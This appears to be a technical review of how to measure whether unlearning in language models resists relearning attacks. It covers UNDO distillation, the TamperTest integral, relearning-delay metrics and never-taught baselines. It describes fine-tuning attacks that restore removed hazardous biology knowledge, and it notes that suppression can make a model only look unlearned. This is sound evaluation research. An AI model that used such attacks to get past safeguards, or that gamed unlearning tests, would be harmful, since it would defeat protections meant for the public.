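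Fabien Roger, of Deeb and Roger, objected in the online discussion that distillation took about 30% of the compute of retraining to reach half the resistance of filtering, when he had hoped for near-complete resistance at 1%. Lee and colleagues replied that the exact percentages mattered less than the comparison between noise levels, and that AI companies might have faster ways to distil. They also suspected that they had trained their original models too little, which would make retraining appear to need unusually little compute. A company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one would avoid most of the extra compute, since it would only have to add unlearning before the distillation.

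### The WMDP test

For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning with MaxEnt or RMU. They planned seven kinds of attack, with different text formats and lengths, and varied the learning rate for each. Some attacks shrank the model's weights slightly before fine-tuning. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these than to the others, so a search that varied only the learning rate would have made it look more robust.

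The team ran every attack against UNDO but only the most promising ones against the other methods, which if anything put UNDO at a disadvantage. Each curve is an average over four seeds. UNDO slowed relearning after both kinds of unlearning, on both the biology and the cybersecurity questions.

It also lowered general knowledge scores on MMLU by about 5 points on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability, so UNDO lost the clear lead it had in the small tests. The damage could not be increased because the model could not recover from more.

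| α | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 (used for WMDP) | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 (used to compare methods in the small tests) | 25% |

At an α of 0.6, Gemma ended up at chance, which Lee and colleagues attribute to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. In the small tests, models damaged this much needed about 20% of the original training data for arithmetic and 35% for language. For Gemma, those shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that more training would have restored UNDO's lead.

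### From small models to large ones

The small language models had learned little. An English loss of 4.94 means the original model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 140. A student can match such a model fairly quickly, but a model with much more to relearn may need a larger share of its original training.

Korean and English are also unusually easy to separate. They use different scripts, so a teacher's predictions on English text reveal little about Korean. Hazardous biology shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, which makes it more like the stories about trees, where distillation failed.

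Lee and colleagues call their attack much stronger than those in similar papers, but that depends on whether strength is measured by the number of tokens or by their number relative to the original training text. Their attack used 8 million tokens of Korean, equal to 0.4% of the original model's training text. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used far more tokens, but these equaled only about 0.06% of their models' training text.

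Other work does find a gap between suppressing knowledge and never learning it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model unlearned with RMU returned to its original loss on the removed subject within 50 steps, while a model trained on strictly filtered data took 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using for each the learning rate that restored the knowledge in the fewest steps. The advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens against the most effective filter as against RMU, but only 1.5 times as many against a filter that removed whole documents. These comparisons suggest that ordinary unlearning will remain weaker than filtering in larger models, but they don't show whether distillation can close the gap.

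Results from one or two datasets can also mislead. *UNO* (2025) attacked image generators that had unlearned one class of picture and compared them with retrained models. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

The filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models would allow a much better test. A team could unlearn the biology knowledge from the unfiltered model, distil the result, and attack it alongside the filtered model at several learning rates. If distillation again needed 20 to 35% of the original training text, it would use about 110 to 190 billion tokens.

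## Reducing a relearning curve to one number: the tamper resistance integral

A relearning curve can hold a hundred scores, which is too many for comparing a long list of models, so papers usually report only the score at the end of the attack. That score doesn't show how long a safeguard lasted. Two safeguards could both end at 70% on the WMDP biology questions even if one failed at step 50 and the other lasted eight times as long, until step 400.

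Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) use this example in *TamperTest* to argue for measuring the whole attack. Their framework, presented at an ICLR workshop, tests a model at regular intervals during fine-tuning and combines the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral.

### The formula

At each step t, the model gets a tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP biology. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests: MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and ARC (school science). The integral is the area under this score over an attack of T steps:

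TRI = ∫₀ᵀ TRS(t) dt

Multiplying safety by capability gives a low score to a model that fails WMDP questions but also fails everything else. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply at each step because multiplying the averages at the end would let a model score well by being safe and capable at different times. Suppose safety is 0.9 and capability is 0.1 for the first half of an attack, and the values then swap. The score is 0.09 throughout, but multiplying the two averages would give 0.25.

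The published values, which run from 0.145 to 0.358, must be areas divided by 500, the number of steps in each attack. Each value is therefore the model's average score during the attack. The integral as written would give much larger values, since a model that scored 0.3 throughout would have an area of 500 × 0.3 = 150.

### An early failure and a late one

Take two invented models that answer 30% of the WMDP questions correctly until their safeguards fail and 70% afterwards, with capability fixed at 0.6. Each scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 before the failure and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 after it. Testing every 100 steps, as Dahlgren and Muhamed do, gives these scores:

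| Model | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at step 50 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fails just after step 400 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The trapezoid rule is a standard way to estimate the area under a curve from a few points. It joins neighbouring scores with straight lines, so the area under each interval is the interval's width times the average of the scores at its two ends.

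Early failure: 100 × (0.42 + 0.18)/2 + 400 × 0.18 = 30 + 72 = 102, an average of 0.204

Late failure: 400 × 0.42 + 100 × (0.42 + 0.18)/2 = 168 + 30 = 198, an average of 0.396

The final scores are identical, but the late failure gets almost twice the integral, which is what the measure is for.

The estimate is rough. The straight line from step 400 to step 500 treats the second model as declining gradually, when it failed abruptly. Its true area is 186 and its true average is 0.372, so the rule overestimates the average by 0.024. The spacing of the tests also hides what happens between them, so a model that failed at step 5 would get the same 0.204 as one that failed at step 95.

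Real attacks can raise accuracy this fast. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, a LoRA attack on Qwen3-8B after unlearning by gradient ascent raised WMDP biology accuracy from 38.9% to 61.0% in the first 25 steps, and then only to 64.5% by step 100. The trapezoid rule applied to all three scores gives an average accuracy of 59.6% over the 100 steps. Applying it to only the first and last scores gives 51.7%, which makes the model look more resistant than it was.

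### A longer attack and a logarithmic axis

The gap between the two invented models also depends on how long the tester runs the attack. If nothing changes after step 500, extending the attack to 5,000 steps adds the same area to both models and divides each total by ten times as many steps, so the gap shrinks to a tenth of its size.

A logarithmic step axis reduces this effect by giving equal space to equal ratios, so steps 1 to 10 take up as much room as steps 100 to 1,000. The table uses the exact moments of failure, and the logarithmic axis starts at step 1.

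| Step axis | Attack length | Fails at 50 | Fails at 400 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.168 |
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 0.182 | 0.199 | 0.017 |
| Logarithmic | 500 | 0.331 | 0.411 | 0.080 |
| Logarithmic | 5,000 | 0.290 | 0.349 | 0.059 |

The longer attack shrinks the gap to a tenth of its size on a linear axis, but by only about a quarter on a logarithmic axis. However, using a logarithmic axis requires many early tests, because the first 100 steps of a 500-step attack take up 74% of the axis.

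The right axis depends on the purpose. The ordinary axis suits a tester who cares about each extra step, perhaps because typical users stop after a few hundred. For a determined attacker, the difference between 50 and 400 steps matters very little, and a 5,000-step average that barely separates the two models is arguably the more accurate result. Readers can't compare two integrals unless they know that both cover the same number of steps.

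### Different curves with the same area

Even with the length fixed, very different models can tie. In this example, all three have an average of exactly 0.30 over 500 steps:

- The first answers 30% of WMDP questions correctly until step 250 and 70% afterwards, with capability at 0.6.
- The second answers 50% correctly from start to finish, also with capability at 0.6.
- The third stays at 25%, the guessing level, but its capability is only 0.4.

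The first model is a better choice than the second for someone who needs protection against accidental recovery in the first 200 steps, but the second is better for someone worried about long attacks, at least on this evidence. The third model shows no biology knowledge but has lost a third of its general ability. Dahlgren and Muhamed publish the safety and capability curves separately in their appendix, so readers can see which kind of model they are looking at.

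### The ranking of eleven models

Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four attacks on each of eleven models, using full fine-tuning with AdamW, a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 8. One attack used biology papers, one used synthetic conversations about biology, and one used the WMDP forget set. The last began with harmless text and switched to forget-set data partway through. The WMDP test and each general test used 100 fixed questions.

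Three of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a published defense: LAT, circuit breaking or TAR.

| Rank | Model | Defense | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | Circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
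| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

Two undefended models beat every defended one, and TAR comes last. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that LAT outperforms the undefended baseline, but its lead is 0.005, and the baseline is Llama 3.1 while the defended models are built on Llama 3. The difference between the two base models could easily be larger than that lead. The paper does not report a result for Llama 3 8B Instruct without a defense, which would be the obvious comparison.

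The small test also makes narrow gaps unreliable. With 100 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 5 points, which at a capability of 0.6 changes the integral by 0.03. Repeating the test on the same questions doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Some of that error cancels when two models answer the same set, but probably not enough to separate ranks 3, 4 and 5, which span 0.005.

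The integral also averages over the four attacks, whereas a worst-case curve would follow the most successful attack at each step. A safeguard that stopped three attacks and failed completely against the fourth could still score well.

### Why TAR scored below the guessing level

The paper gives two values for TAR, 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text. TAR ranks last with either value, since the next-lowest model has 0.194. We can't tell which value is right from the separate averages for safety (0.917) and capability (0.144). Their product is 0.132, but an average of products need not equal the product of the averages.

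The safety figure is stranger, because it means the TAR model answered about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, when random guessing would get 25%. With 100 questions, 8% is almost four standard errors below chance. Loss of biology knowledge can't explain this result, since a model without that knowledge should still score about 25%.

Unusable answers can lower a model's score. *TamperTest* runs on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Solvers* explains that Inspect's multiple-choice tool has the model write a reply, which a scoring program then reads. The usual WMDP test instead compares the scores of the letters A to D, so it always finds an answer. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts a reply in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the total. The policy states this rule for two other scoring programs and describes the 2026 version of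 Inspect, but the multiple-choice program probably treats such replies similarly.

TAR's accuracy would be about 8% if a third of its replies contained a usable letter and those letters were guesses, or if a sixth of its replies were usable and half of those were correct. The model would have no knowledge of biology in the first case and might have a fair amount in the second, but the safety score can't distinguish the two.

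The capability score of 14.4% supports this explanation, because it is very low for multiple-choice tests on harmless subjects. TAR lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by roughly 27 points before any attack, and Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 of those points to replies that ignored the requested answer format. The rest came from wrong answers, so formatting is unlikely to fully explain the low score in *TamperTest* either.

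Multiplying by capability kept a broken model from ranking first here. But the paper's description of the 0.917 as "high safety" is misleading on its own. Counting any accuracy below 25% as 25%, as Qian and colleagues do with their starting scores, would cap safety at 0.75. Reporting the share of unusable replies would be even better.

### Scoring a model that never unlearned anything

Eight of the eleven models have no special defense, so an attack has no removed knowledge to recover. The circuit-breaking model may belong with them, because it appears to be the released model that Hossain and colleagues tested as a safeguard for refusals. For these models, the integral measures how badly they answer biology questions during the attack, multiplied by how well they answer other questions.

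This can reward a model for being weak. Suppose an undefended model is equally good at biology and everything else, with accuracy a on both, and the attack changes nothing. Its score is (1 − a) × a, which is highest when a is 0.5:

| Accuracy on both | Integral |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.16 |

None of these three models has a safeguard, yet the one with medium ability looks the most resistant. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that tamper resistance appears unrelated to model size, noting that Qwen3 1.7B beats both the 0.6B and 4B versions. A score that peaks at medium ability could produce that pattern without any difference in resistance. They also suggest that Phi-3 ranked first because its synthetic training data was carefully chosen, much like the filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*. That is a reasonable guess, but a model trained on little biology would score low from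 step 0, and resistance depends on whether it then learns slowly.

The published score for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.316, seems too high given that O'Brien and colleagues found the model answers 72.43% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. If that accuracy held throughout the attack, safety would be 0.276, and the integral couldn't exceed 0.276 even with perfect capability. With a more realistic capability of 0.6, safety would have to average about 0.53 to reach the published score, which means a biology accuracy of only 47%.

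The 100 questions may have been harder than average, or the model may have written some replies that the program couldn't read. The attack may also have damaged the model. In that case, an ordinary model with no safeguard appeared safer because fine-tuning on biology made it worse at answering biology questions.

A reference model would help with all of this. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) compares how much a score recovers during relearning in an unlearned model with how much it recovers in a model trained without the forget set. Without such a model, a tester could at least subtract each model's score at step 0, so that the result reflects what the attack changed.

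### Is the integral stable across settings?

Dahlgren and Muhamed write that the integral is stable across attack configurations, "suggesting that our metric captures intrinsic model properties rather than configuration artifacts". Their appendix varies two settings, the relearning set and the batch size.

The evidence on relearning sets is fairly good. All eleven models underwent all four attacks, and Phi-3, Qwen3 1.7B and the LAT model did consistently well. But every attack used full fine-tuning with the same learning rate, optimizer and training length.

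The evidence on batch size comes only from Llama 3.1 8B, whose integral was 0.314 with a batch size of 8 and 0.292 with a batch size of 4. The main table gives 0.316 for this model. The difference between the two batch sizes is 0.022, although the figure's caption puts it at less than 0.02. Dahlgren and Muhamed compare this difference with the full range of the ranking, 0.145 to 0.358, and conclude that the rankings are robust to batch size.

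That comparison is too generous. Seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 0.022. A score of 0.292 would also put Llama 3.1 just below the circuit-breaking model instead of above it. The circuit-breaking model's score might also fall with the smaller batch, but an experiment on one model can't show whether the ranking changes.

The appendix leaves out the learning rate, warmup and LoRA, which mattered a great deal in Chen and colleagues' sweep and in the re-test of TAR. If the integral is calculated at only one learning rate, any problem with that rate also affects the integral. Calling the result an intrinsic property of the model would require at least a learning-rate sweep and a second attack length.

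### Thresholds, final gaps and early averages

Other summaries capture different parts of the curve. The table applies four of them to invented models whose capability stays at 0.6. The first three models' WMDP scores rise from 30% to 70% when they fail, and the last model's score stays at 50%.

| Model | Final accuracy | Steps to 60% | Average accuracy, first 100 steps | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
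| Fails at 50 | 70% | 50 | 50% | 0.204 |
| Fails at 250 | 70% | 250 | 30% | 0.300 |
| Fails at 400 | 70% | 400 | 30% | 0.372 |
| Constant | 50% | Never | 50% | 0.300 |

The number of steps to a threshold is the easiest of these to explain, and continuing the attack after the model crosses the threshold doesn't change it. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models, tests accuracy every 100 steps and estimates the crossing point by drawing a straight line between the results on either side of it. If accuracy is 48% at step 200 and 60% at step 300, the estimate for a 50% threshold is 200 + 100 × 2/12, or about 217 steps.

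With widely spaced tests, this estimate can be far off. The unlearned Qwen3-8B model described above had passed 60% by step 25. A tester with only the scores at steps 0 and 100 would have put the crossing at step 82.

The choice of threshold matters too, and *Lost but not erased* calls its own threshold arbitrary. If the threshold were 45% instead of 60%, the constant model in the table would have crossed it before the attack began, instead of never crossing it. A model that never crosses can only be recorded as "more than 500 steps", which makes averaging difficult. The measure also leaves out everything above the threshold, so a model that levels off at 61% can score the same as one that reaches 90%.

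A final gap instead measures how much knowledge returns in the end. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) continues relearning until accuracy settles, then reports the total increase, which it calls the Accuracy Gap. The paper tests a model that handles both images and text and was trained to forget visual knowledge. Relearning on 20% of the forget data raised accuracy from 29.3% to 30.6%, a gap of 1.3 points.

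The paper's definition compares the final score with "the accuracy of the original model", but its calculation uses the unlearned model just before the attack. This matters because a small gap from the model before unlearning would mean almost complete recovery. Waiting for accuracy to settle removes the arbitrary stopping point, but it discards all information about how quickly the model relearns.

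An early average covers only the start of the attack, such as the first 100 steps. It suits questions about accidental recovery and depends less on the total attack length the tester chooses. However, it can't distinguish failure at step 250 from failure at step 400 in the table, and it isn't very informative without several tests in those first 100 steps.

### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, also use an area, but they measure error on the forgotten data and leave out general ability. Their definition is

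RCD = ∫₀^∞ [error(t) − best reachable error] dt

where error(t) is the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning. A model that relearns quickly has a small area, so higher values mean more resistance. Because the integral has no end point, a longer attack changes the result very little once the model has relearned everything. This fixes the problem that the average has with attack length.

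In practice, Tran and Woo retrain image classifiers on the forget set for 100 epochs of SGD and add up 1 minus accuracy after each epoch. A model stuck at 0% would score about 100. They report these values in one comparison:

| Model | Delay | Share of retrained model's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 44.91 | 100% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 30.82 | 69% |
| SCRUB | 8.37 | 19% |
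| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 4.32 | 10% |

SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. The order makes sense, since the retrained model never saw that data and takes longest to learn it. The retrained model also provides a baseline for the other figures, which values in *TamperTest* lack. SCRUB's 8.37 would be hard to interpret alone, but it is a fifth of the retrained model's delay, which is strong evidence that information remained.

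A simple calculation shows what makes the delay large. If the error starts at a distance g from its best value and each step closes a fraction r of the remaining gap, the total is

g + g(1 − r) + g(1 − r)² + … = g / r

With g = 0.8 and r = 0.02, the delay is 40. Tran and Woo prove a bound of this form for gradient descent on convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. In their bound, r is the curvature of the loss in its flattest direction divided by the curvature in its steepest. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound is only a guide for them.

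A developer can increase the delay by raising the starting error or by making the model harder to train. Making it harder to train needn't remove any knowledge. Tran and Woo's unlearning method, which adds noise to the weights and can use gradient ascent on the forget set, is designed to do both. It scored well on image classifiers under SGD.

The advantage disappeared when Tran and Woo switched to Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for relearning on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Adding noise and gradient ascent to two existing unlearning methods lowered the delay from 538 to 517 and from 530 to 507, so the modified models relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo acknowledge that their approach is less effective against Adam. They did not test language models, for which attackers normally use optimizers of this kind.

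The learning rate also affects the delay. Tran and Woo tried 1e-4, 1e-5 and 1e-6 and found only minor changes in the ranking. When the task was to forget whole image classes, however, the scores at 1e-6 were almost indistinguishable, probably because 100 epochs at that rate barely changed the models. The sum then mostly reflects each model's error before the attack. Running until the error levels off would solve this in principle, but at 1e-6 it could take around a hundred times as many epochs as at 1e-4.

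## Comparing relearning with first learning: chess and grammar models

A relearning time means little without a baseline. To get one, the tester can give a never-taught model the same training and calculate the saving:

saving = tokens the never-taught model needs / tokens the unlearned model needs

If the never-taught model needs 10 million tokens and the unlearned model needs 2 million, the saving is 5. A saving of 1 means the unlearned model has no advantage, and a saving below 1 means it learns more slowly than the never-taught model. If the never-taught model doesn't reach the target score, the tester can still compare the two models' scores after equal amounts of training.

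### An exact reference for image classifiers

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) compared scores in this way in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and made them unlearn 500 pictures of airplanes, a tenth of the class. Training one classifier takes about three hours, so they could also train an exact reference model on everything except those 500 pictures. They count unlearning as successful if, after the same attack on both models, the unlearned model does no better on the forgotten pictures than the reference model.

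As in Golatkar and colleagues' tests, a retrained model could already classify most ordinary pictures of the class, including nearly all typical or randomly chosen airplanes. The team therefore used unusual airplanes, of which the retrained model classified slightly under half correctly.

They then trained each model for ten epochs on the retain set alone. The retrained model stayed just under 50%, while models unlearned with SCRUB, circuit breaking or random labels rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model learned almost nothing about the 500 pictures from the retain set, so the unlearned models must have kept information about them. A simple privacy test, which uses a model's loss to predict whether a picture was in the training data, had not detected this. Its predictions were right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, when chance is 50%.

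Siddiqui and colleagues found that models resisted the attack better when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original. One of their methods adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. The attack raised the resulting model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures from 45.8% to 58.6%. This is a much better result than SCRUB's, but the final accuracy is still about 9 points above the retrained model's. Weight distance may be a poor guide to robustness in language models, since it was only a weak predictor in the 30 models used to test FRAG.

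### A never-taught model is not a blank one

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured learning times directly. In their main experiments, they trained language models on chess games, with one move per token, and studied how the models learned to respond to check. The player to move is in check in about 7% of positions and must get out of it. To withhold this skill, they left the replies to check in the text but removed them from the loss, so the model received them as input but wasn't trained to predict them.

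They later put the replies back into the loss and counted how many tokens it took before the model gave 60% of its probability to legal replies. The table shows the results for a model with 64 million parameters.

| Chess training before the replies returned | Tokens needed to learn the skill |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 110 million |
| 97 million tokens | 12 million |
| 193 million tokens | 1.0 million |
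| 644 million tokens | 0.27 million |

In the last row, a model that had never trained on the skill learned it about 400 times faster than one starting from random weights. If a tester compared an unlearned model against one starting from random weights, this general chess ability would look like leftover knowledge. Much of the skill comes from ordinary play. Models trained only on games without checks gave the top rank among the legal replies to the move actually played in 65 to 68% of test positions, compared with 68 to 71% for fully trained models.

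The never-taught reference model must match the unlearned model in general ability. The reference trained on 97 million tokens needs 44 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the one trained on 644 million. Comparing a well-trained unlearned model with the weaker reference would therefore make relearning appear to need far fewer tokens than first learning, even if unlearning had removed the skill completely.

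The result also depends on which training steps the tester counts. The table leaves out 50 preparatory steps, which contained no replies to check. Including them would raise the last figure to 6.8 million tokens and reduce the advantage over random weights from about 400-fold to 16-fold. Batch size also affects the ratio. One never-taught model with 9.7 million parameters needed 32% as many tokens as a model with random weights when both used batches of 16 sequences, but only 5% when both used batches of 256. Giving both models the same schedule makes the comparison fair, but the ratio may still vary with the schedule chosen.

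### Skills removed after training

To measure what unlearning leaves behind, Marosi and Antal trained other models on the replies and then removed the skill in four ways. Two methods continued training without the replies in the loss, one for 8 million tokens and the other for 64 million. The third combined gradient ascent on the replies with ordinary training on the other moves. The fourth, like RMU, pushed the model's activations in check positions towards a fixed random direction. Marosi and Antal paired each resulting model with one of the same size that had never been taught the skill and had nearly the same loss on all other moves.

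The models with knowledge removed often started with higher scores than the never-taught models they were paired with, which would have given them a head start. Marosi and Antal therefore counted a never-taught model's tokens only after it reached its partner's starting score. As in Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments, models with equal scores at this point went on to learn at different speeds.

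| Skill | Parameters | Comparisons | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to check in chess | 9.7 to 163 million | 26 | 5 to 20 |
| Closing rings in written molecules | 9.7 and 24 million | 24 | 4 to 11 |
| Subject–verb agreement in English | 300 million | 7 | 0.8 to 2.7 |

The chess range probably understates how much knowledge remained. Of the 52 chess models that had undergone removal, 26 reached the target during the preparatory steps, before replies to check were added back to the loss. They had no relearning time to measure, so the comparison leaves out the fastest recoveries.

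Gradient ascent was especially easy to reverse. Marosi and Antal scored each model by the probability it gave to legal replies, divided by the total it gave to legal replies and moves that leave the king in danger. When ordinary training resumed on other moves, with the replies left out of the loss, the gradient-ascent models' scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 within 12 steps, while those of never-taught models changed by less than 0.03.

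The molecule models show why a tester should also try an attack that includes the removed material. In their text format, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. After the RMU-like removal, 240 steps of further training without those digits in the loss did not restore the skill (the score was still at most 0.09). But when the loss included the digits again, these models learned to place them 3.7 to 6.5 times faster than models that had never been taught the skill. The ratios are approximate because the models with the skill removed needed only one to three steps.

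For subject–verb agreement, removal was incomplete. On a test where the model chooses between two verb forms, such as "is" and "are", the models that had gone through removal scored 0.61 to 0.74, while the never-taught models scored about 0.50, or chance. Marosi and Antal link the smaller saving to this incomplete removal. With only seven comparisons, the saving of 0.8 could be noise. But it came from a model that still had some of the skill before the attack, so a saving below 1 would have been a poor reason to call that skill removed.

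### Training only part of the model

Testers must also train the same weights in both models. Marosi and Antal examined this by training never-taught chess models to reply to check, updating only some of their weights. Training one block (a group of layers) in the upper half of the model, or LoRA adapters of rank 4 or 16, took 1.3 to 7.4 times as many tokens as full training. If a tester used full fine-tuning on an unlearned model and LoRA on its reference, this difference alone could produce a saving of 7.

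Some restrictions slowed learning much more: training only the lowest block took 39 to 50 times as many tokens in the 64-million-parameter models, and the smaller models didn't reach the target within the budget. Marosi and Antal tried three learning rates for each restriction, which reduces the confound in the earlier LoRA comparison. For some adapters the highest rate worked best, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap. These models were learning the skill for the first time, so the results don't measure how well LoRA recovers a removed skill.

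### Slower than random weights

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* that some rules took longer to relearn than to learn from random weights. They trained models on an artificial grammar that builds sequences of 16 tokens. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions, or rules. Luo and colleagues first trained the models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six.

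The models quickly stopped producing the deleted rules but could still interpret them. When a deleted rule appeared earlier in a sequence, the models predicted the continuation about as well as before. A simple classifier could also identify from their activations which symbol the rule had expanded.

Only much longer fine-tuning destroyed this information. Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different kinds of weight change. If updates keep pushing a weight in the same direction, the distance it moves in t steps at learning rate η is proportional to η × t. If the updates fluctuate randomly, they partly cancel out and the distance grows as η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second. Their experiments fit this pattern, so tripling the learning rate suppresses the rules in about a third of the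 steps and destroys the information in about a ninth.

To measure relearning, the team trained the models on the full grammar again until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules they used, close to the normal 50%. While the information was still intact, the models relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than a network with random weights learned them. At the lowest level, relearning was slower from every starting point.

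The lowest-level rules determine which pairs of tokens can appear together, and a random network learns them in very few steps. The fine-tuned model had learned to give the deleted pairs almost no probability, so it had to undo this suppression before it could use the knowledge it retained. Suppose undoing the suppression takes 200 steps and using the knowledge takes another 10, while a never-taught model needs 100 steps in total. The saving is then 100/210, or about 0.48, even though the unlearned model kept the knowledge.

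Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove removal. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, relearning also became slower with longer earlier fine-tuning, even while the classifier could still detect the deleted rules in the activations. A developer could make a model look more thoroughly unlearned just by suppressing the knowledge more strongly. The experiment used one seed. It also doesn't measure the saving as defined here, because its baseline was random weights rather than a never-taught model, but the same problem would apply with that baseline.

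Luo and colleagues did include a never-taught model in a test with English and French. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on both languages, fine-tuned it on English alone, then trained it on both again. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps or more, it relearned French nearly as slowly as a model trained only on English. By then its activations also distinguished less clearly between real French sentences and scrambled ones. Together, these two results are better evidence of removal than slow relearning alone.

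### Relative relearning scores

In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for models that process both images and text. Its relearning test retrains the unlearned model and a model trained without the forget set, using the same examples, steps, learning rate and trainable weights for both. They treat faster recovery in the unlearned model as evidence that information remained, and warn that final accuracy after unlimited retraining isn't enough to show this.

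A relative relearning score expresses this comparison as one number, for example the never-taught model's gain divided by the unlearned model's gain. If the never-taught model gains 5 points and the unlearned model gains 25, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that both models gained the same amount.

The main ranking in *Open-MMUnlearning* instead uses absolute scores, which are much harder to interpret. Its robustness score combines results after relearning, after compressing the weights, and from classifiers applied to the model's activations, and higher is better. The never-taught model scored 0.839, but the original model, which had unlearned nothing, scored 0.835. Gradient ascent scored 0.996, although its utility was only 0.066.

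Relative scores can mislead when the test is poor at detecting the knowledge. The benchmark also uses relearning to check the reliability of 13 measures of forgetting. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions scored 0.978 on this check, where 1 is best, but only 0.626 at distinguishing models that had learned the material from those that had not, where chance is 0.5. A test this weak will barely detect the knowledge returning, so both models may show similar gains even if one recovers much more.

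### When no never-taught model exists

For a large model, an older model may serve as a substitute reference if the facts are newer than its training data, as Phi-1.5 did in Hu and colleagues' test with invented authors. But if the two models differ in general ability, the comparison has the same problem as the chess models with too little training.

Small models can provide a rough estimate of how many tokens first learning takes. Marosi and Antal used models of up to 431 million parameters to work out how this number depends on a model's general progress, then withheld the capitals of countries from the training data of models with 7 billion parameters. When the capitals were restored, the larger models needed 0.28 to 1.45 times as many tokens to learn them as the small models' results predicted. With an error of more than threefold, a 20-fold saving would still be convincing, but a twofold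 saving would be meaningless. The estimate also may not hold for fully trained models, because the 7-billion-parameter models had trained on less than 4 billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the *Deep Ignorance* models.

Another option is a control task for the same model. Marosi and Antal made one by scrambling the chess replies with a fixed code that always replaced a given correct move with the same other move. Models starting from random weights took almost equally long to learn the real and scrambled rules. Never-taught models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Their general chess knowledge helped them learn the real rule even though they had never trained on it, so faster learning of a real skill doesn't show that an unlearned model kept it.

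The control should work better for arbitrary facts, such as Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, because general knowledge doesn't help a model learn them. A tester could train one copy of the unlearned model on the correct birthdays and another on the same birthdays shuffled among the same people. If the first copy learned faster, the unlearned weights probably still held some of the correct answers. If it didn't, suppression of the correct answers might be hiding the difference. Deeb and Roger's method doesn't measure learning speed, and it needs a never-taught model only to check that the facts are independent.

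How quickly a model appears to relearn can also depend on the test. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had filtered 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. When they trained it further on general text with the Rust material restored, it closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of what the unfiltered model had needed from random weights. Counting the Rust text in its training data before the attack raises that share to 28%. Its ability to write Rust improved much more slowly. After 126 million tokens, it had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but only 20% of its programs compiled, compared with 18% before the attack and about 44% for the unfiltered model.
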